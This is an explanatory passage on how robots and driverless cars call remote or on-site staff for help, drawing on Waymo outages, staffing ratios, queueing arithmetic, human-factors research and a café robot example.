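Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. At the hearing in March 2026, the company said it had given hotline staff more training and set up a triage system for urgent problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also wants companies to have backup remote staff for large failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help with disturbances the cars were not prepared for.

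Under rules for autonomous vehicles that California adopted in April 2026, companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some of the rules take effect in stages.

An alert about dark traffic lights does little to help with other disturbances. On 4 July 2026, several driverless cars stalled among the crowds at San Francisco's fireworks. Some reportedly ran out of battery, and removing some of them took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how Waymo paused its service in the city in November after cars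 got stuck on flooded streets. A backlog of requests may have played no part in either case, but battery life still matters for handoffs because help has to arrive before a car runs out of power.

The food hall could copy Waymo's regional marking by approving a new oat milk carton for all ten robots at once. This would end the flood of calls, but if the new recipe contained dairy, one mistaken approval would affect every robot. Two people should read the ingredients before anyone approves the carton.

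### How many robots one person can look after

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for about 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven driverless vehicle companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their workers step in.

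A version of California's SB 1246 would have required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that this ratio is not tied to measures such as requests per hour. The queueing model supports the objection. Three of the food hall's robots would keep one attendant busy 24% of the time, with an average wait of just over a minute. If each robot called six times an hour instead, the three would create 72 minutes of work an hour, more than one attendant could do. But regulators can check a ratio, whereas they cannot base a limit on request rates that companies keep secret.

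Hotels, restaurants and shops publish little about how long their robots wait for help. The mystery shoppers who tested AI drive-throughs measured only how often employees stepped in. An owner can measure the delays by logging when the robot calls for help, when somebody arrives and when the problem is solved. The log should show the longest waits as well as the average, because a few very long ones can do most of the harm.

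### When the person makes a mistake

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases with less practice. A café employee who hasn't made a latte for six months may no longer notice that the supposed oat milk froths like cow's milk.

Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies that found even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An attendant watching ten video feeds would therefore be a poor safeguard. Waymo's remote workers avoid this problem because they respond to requests instead of monitoring cars continuously, but they have to understand each situation from scratch.

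People vary widely in how long they need to understand a situation. In a simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when asked to do so without time pressure. A café employee has to walk to the robot first, so the owner should plan for slow responses as well as typical ones.

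A prompt but wrong answer from a remote worker can also turn a safe response into a dangerous one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, reports no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

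Driverless vehicle companies told Senator Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. Investigators have not yet established the cause. For the café robot, a tap on "OK" should never override a failed carton scan. The robot could ask the employee to enter the name on the label instead of asking "Is this oat milk?", because a hurried person can answer yes without looking.

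### Asking staff and customers for help

Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016), in *Help, Anyone?*, studied a robot that asked its users for help. The 38 participants worked in pairs on Lego models while the robot carried bricks and instructions between them. In the middle of the session, a hidden operator made every second movement go wrong. The robot then described the problem and how to fix it, as in "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle."

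The person who had last given the robot a command was the most likely to help, followed by whoever was closer. Failures that the participants could fix did not seem to lower their ratings of the robot's intelligence or likability. These results are encouraging, but the task was easy and the participants had just watched an experimenter push the robot. A stranger in a café would not have seen this demonstration and may not know which parts are hot.

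People are generally more willing to help a robot that asks politely and gives a reason. In a group, each person may leave the job to somebody else, so a request to a particular person works better than one that begins "Can somebody please". For an empty cup dispenser, the café robot could say, "Sam, I've run out of cups. Please refill the left-hand tube when you have a moment." For a possible allergy, it should drop the pleasantries, put the danger first and say, "Sam, the customer with order 52 has a milk allergy and may have been given milk. Come now."

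Asking the customer takes no staff time, but the robot should ask only for facts she already knows, such as what she ordered or whether she has drunk anything. It should leave physical repairs to staff.

### The case for calling less often

A drinks robot that calls an employee whenever it is unsure saves her little work, and if most of the calls are false alarms, she will learn to ignore them. Too much caution can also cause new problems. Waymo's cars could handle most dark traffic signals, but some blocked junctions while waiting for permission to proceed.

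Unnecessary calls also delay urgent ones. If the food hall's robots made 13 calls an hour instead of 12, the average wait would rise from 16 minutes to 26. But if a single retry fixed five of the 12 failures, such as slipped cups and orders drowned out by a grinder, the remaining seven calls would wait 3.5 minutes on average. The customer with the milk allergy therefore benefits when the robot retries other people's harmless failures, but this doesn't justify remaking her own drink.

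The robot also needs a rule for when nobody comes. Several driverless vehicle companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they can't communicate with a remote worker in time. The café robot has a simpler option, which is to refund the customer, withhold the drink and lock the product line if nobody has answered after two minutes. It should never treat the lack of an answer as permission to pour. If several calls are already waiting, it should also stop taking orders that are likely to need help, as some shops in Seoul did with robot deliveries at their busiest times.
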